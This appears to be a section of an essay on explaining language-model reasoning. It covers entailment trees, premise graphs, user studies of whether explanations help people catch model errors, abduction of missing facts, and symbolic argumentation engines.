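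A patient reader can rebuild this proof because every rule states its conditions and only one rule leads to each conclusion. Step 3 is therefore defensible for logic puzzles, although it leaves the reasoning to the reader. It is less plausible for ordinary language, where the same facts can suggest several conclusions, some of them wrong.

### From a list to a tree

A reader of the shuffled list has to supply the order, the intermediate conclusions and the links. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, tried to have a model supply them. An entailment tree starts from known facts and combines a few at a time into new sentences until it reaches the answer. One tree that their model wrote explains why cheese won't melt in a fridge:

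1. Things stay cold in a cold place, and a refrigerator cools things, so something in a refrigerator stays cold.
2. The cheese is in the fridge, so it stays cold.
3. Cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures, so the cheese won't melt.

To train such models, Dalvi and colleagues built EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, and a different annotator reviewed each tree's steps. Each tree took about 20 minutes, for a total of about 600 hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Dalvi and colleagues set aside the question of which parts of a tree to show a reader, so that they could judge the correctness of a derivation separately from its usefulness. Their trees therefore address the objection to step 3 but not the one to step 1.

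They trained a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters to write a tree for a question and its correct answer. In the easiest task, the model received exactly the facts it needed. In the second, it also received irrelevant facts. In the third, it received 25 sentences that a search retrieved from a large collection. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Input | F1 for facts | All facts right | All steps right | Whole tree right |
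|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed facts | 99.0 | 89.4 | 38.2 | 35.3 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 89.1 | 48.8 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Retrieved sentences | 39.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The first row comes close to a direct test of step 3, with a model as the reader. The model was given a perfect list of facts, but only 35.3% of its trees matched the gold tree. The automatic scoring is too strict, because a tree that combines three facts at once can be as valid as one that combines two and then adds the third. But when people judged 50 of the trees, they accepted only 58%, so the model still failed to turn a perfect list into a valid argument about two times in five.

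In one failure, the question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room. The model selected the right facts but reasoned that because one person is in the dark and another is looking in, the second can see the first. This contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. Scoring only the list of facts would have missed the error.

The model receives the correct answer before it writes a tree, so the tree justifies the answer without recording how any model reached it. Current models would no doubt write better trees, but those trees would have the same limitation.

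*METGEN* (2022) built trees for the same dataset one step at a time. It scores the possible next steps, keeps the most promising partial trees, and continues until one reaches the answer or hits a depth limit. More recent work applies similar structures to the reasoning of large language models. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), each node of a graph holds a smaller question, its answer and the paragraphs that support it, and a link means that one step depends on another's answer. The paper treats the graph as an output to check and does not claim that it shows the model's hidden reasoning. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) extracts graphs from several reasoning traces for the same question, aligns similar steps, and uses the original problem to check the points where the traces disagree.

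Facts can also be linked without forming an argument. *Semantic Chains* (Andreev, 2026) develops a mathematical account of when the facts that justify an answer can form a single chain, and requires separate checks that the facts connect and that they suffice. "Bob is big" and "Bob is heavy" connect because both mention Bob, but neither supports the other, and together they don't prove that he is green.

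Step 4 is therefore reasonable in its weaker form. A correct list of premises is the start of an explanation of why the answer is right, because it supplies the facts for building a tree. EntailmentBank suggests that building the tree can be harder than finding the facts. A list of what the model relied on is likewise the start of an explanation of the model's behaviour, but extending that explanation requires evidence about the model's computation, which a tree of sentences doesn't provide.

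### Do readers catch more errors?

An explanation can be logically complete and still be of little use to a reader, so some researchers have tested explanations on people. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them. The researchers prepared the first examples by a leave-one-out rule, marking a phrase if the question could not be answered without it.

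They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, allowing at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
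| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlighting made readers faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. By these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help on real datasets for that reason. But if the model is right more than about 78% of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading it will be right more often than readers with highlights. Highlights made readers worse at catching the model's occasional errors, which is the reason to check such a model.

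In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the kind of help. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

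| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the share of wrong answers that readers caught differed greatly. Readers rejected about 74% of the wrong answers when they had the article, 81% when they had the paragraphs and only 40% when they had the explanation. These rates are inferred from the table, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The readers with paragraphs were also more likely to reject correct answers. The differences in how often readers accepted answers came mainly from lists and summaries, which are harder to check.

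Irons and colleagues suggest that gathering evidence for people helps them, while recommending a decision makes them less alert. This favours a plain list of facts over a persuasive account, although the list in their experiment came from a search, not from a test of what the model used. The experiment may also exaggerate the danger of explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answers. Participants who believed this check was independent had good reason to trust it.

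The choice of questions also matters. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. Participants who had neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. Readers without help judge answers to such questions poorly, so a form of help that fails on easier questions might still be better than no help on these.

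None of these studies has people predict how a model's answer would change if someone changed a fact, which would better test whether they understand the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests predictions about a model's behaviour, but a second model makes them.

### An interactive premise tree

The closest thing to a user test of premise trees is a study of ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for checking long reasoning traces. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built the tool and describe it in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and links each claim to its premises using the method from Mukherjee and colleagues. It checks factual claims with a web search and uses a logic solver to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The reader sees a diagram in which red marks the suspected errors and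 the later steps that depend on them.

One participant used it on an arithmetic problem with a 97-step trace. She selected the final answer, saw that it depended on a suspect step, and followed the red links back to the source. The trace included a statement that the subtraction required borrowing one from the thousands, but the thousands digit stayed the same.

Sixteen people used the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes, on this problem and on a question about baseball statistics. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, 6.00 for judging whether the answer was correct, and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading. Some found the diagram unreadable where many links crossed, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

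Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps more than reading plain text, but no group in the study worked from plain text alone, and the results are ratings rather than counts of errors found. People may also have liked the tool because it marked errors for them, whether or not the premise links helped. The HoT experiment shows that a display can make checking feel easier while making it less accurate, so ratings aren't enough.

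The marks are often wrong. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the tool found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a standard prompt. But its average precision was only 31%, against 43% for GPT-5, so most of the steps it flags in a typical trace are not errors. Almost half of the false alarms occurred because the tool misjudged an early step and then flagged many of the steps that depend on it. Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because a reader can dismiss them, whereas finding a missed error means searching the whole trace.

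Faults in a tree can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Graphionale* (2026) examined 180 graphs of models' stated reasons. Of the 60 that led to wrong answers, 43% contained invented or incorrect evidence and 17% omitted a critical constraint. Graphs that led to correct answers had almost none of these faults. But a reader has to check the evidence to find them, because an invented fact looks the same in a diagram as a real one.

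### Correcting an answer by editing a premise

Clark and colleagues hoped that people would teach a system by correcting the wrong facts it had used. Suppose a reader knows that Erin is not cold. The shuffled list doesn't include the conclusion "Erin is cold", so nothing on it looks wrong. A tree includes that conclusion and shows that it comes from her being quiet and young and the rule that quiet, young people are cold. The reader can trace these links back to find the premise to change. Deleting only the intermediate conclusion wouldn't help, since the model could derive it again.

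Editing the right premise still may not change the answer. RuleTaker kept its answer after about one in five deletions of a critical premise. An answer can also stay the same because another proof remains, or because the model keeps using a false fact that it learned in training.

Editing a rule also affects more than one answer. If someone deletes "Big people are rough", the theory no longer proves that any big person is rough. This helps when the rule is false, because one correction fixes many answers. If the rule is usually right and Bob is an exception, it is better to add the exception than to delete the rule. Neither a list nor a tree shows whether the rule is false or Bob is an exception.

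The participants in the ReasonDiag study wanted to correct faulty steps directly, and some complained that the tool "only marks it but does not resolve it". Chen and colleagues leave editing to future work.

### Finding the missing fact

If someone asks why "Bob is kind" is false, the natural explanation is that nothing makes Bob young. This explanation refers to a fact that isn't in the theory, so no removal test could find it.

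Tafjord and colleagues trained ProofWriter to find such facts, a task they call abduction. The model receives a theory and a statement that the theory can't prove, and must list every fact that would by itself make the statement provable, apart from the statement itself. For "Dave is green", the correct list is "Dave is big" and "Dave is rough". If no single fact would be enough, the correct output is "None".

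A theorem prover produced the gold lists by testing every possible fact for each theory to see whether adding it would prove the statement. The trained model gave exactly the right list for 94.5% of about 7,000 questions, with an F1 of 97.4%. On theories from the deeper dataset, it gave the right list for 93.5% of questions.

The model found fewer of the missing facts when they completed longer proofs. On the first set of questions, it found 98.5% of the facts that would complete a depth-1 proof, 90.3% at depth 3 and 75.8% at depth 4. At depth 5 it found only 36.8%, but there were just 19 such facts. On the hand-written rules about birds, all its lists were correct. On the electrical rules, it did worse as the rules became more complex, and for one set it gave the right list for only 62% of questions.

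A missing fact also answers a contrastive question. Someone who asks why Dave is kind but Bob isn't learns that the difference is being young. A user who knows that Bob is young can correct the answer by adding that fact. A long list of missing facts is less helpful, and some questions in the data have as many as 11 correct alternatives. Nothing in the theory shows which of them is likely to be true.

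Tafjord and colleagues suggest another use for models that combine the supplied text with what they learned in training. If a text states only that mammals breathe air and a model answers that whales do too, abduction could supply "Whales are mammals", and ProofWriter could then write the complete proof. This would make the argument explicit, but it wouldn't show that the model had used that fact, because the model might simply have learned that whales breathe air.

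### When a symbolic engine does the reasoning

Another approach removes that uncertainty by doing the reasoning outside the language model. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a symbolic engine, a program that applies explicit rules, derives the conclusions. Templates turn its rules and derivations into English sentences. An optional language model answers questions about the results and translates users' plain English into proposed formal rules.

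The largest built-in example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. It has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the engine builds 77 arguments. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule makes an exception because his testimony was inconsistent. The engine accepts that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball and rejects the conclusion that Popov has possession of it.

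A user who asks why the engine accepts a conclusion sees the argument for it, the objections to that argument and the replies to those objections. This is closer to a contrastive explanation than a proof is, because it also includes the case for the opposite conclusion. Users can suspend an assumption or a rule, and before they confirm the edit, the system shows which conclusions would change. For example, activating an assumption about fairness changes the status of "the proceeds should be divided equally" from absent to undecided.

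In such a system, a derivation lists the premises the engine used, so it is a faithful account of the engine's reasoning. The language model's contributions are less certain. Bowers and colleagues therefore use a program to check that every quotation in the model's answers appears in the source documents. The program also rejects badly formed rules, and the user must approve each proposed rule before it takes effect.

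Someone still has to write down the facts and rules, and the engine does not use the source documents directly. Two runs of the language model may translate the same sentence into different rules, and both rules can pass the checks on form. The user then has to judge which rule matches what they meant. If they choose wrongly, the conclusion can be wrong even though the explanation is faithful to the engine's reasoning.
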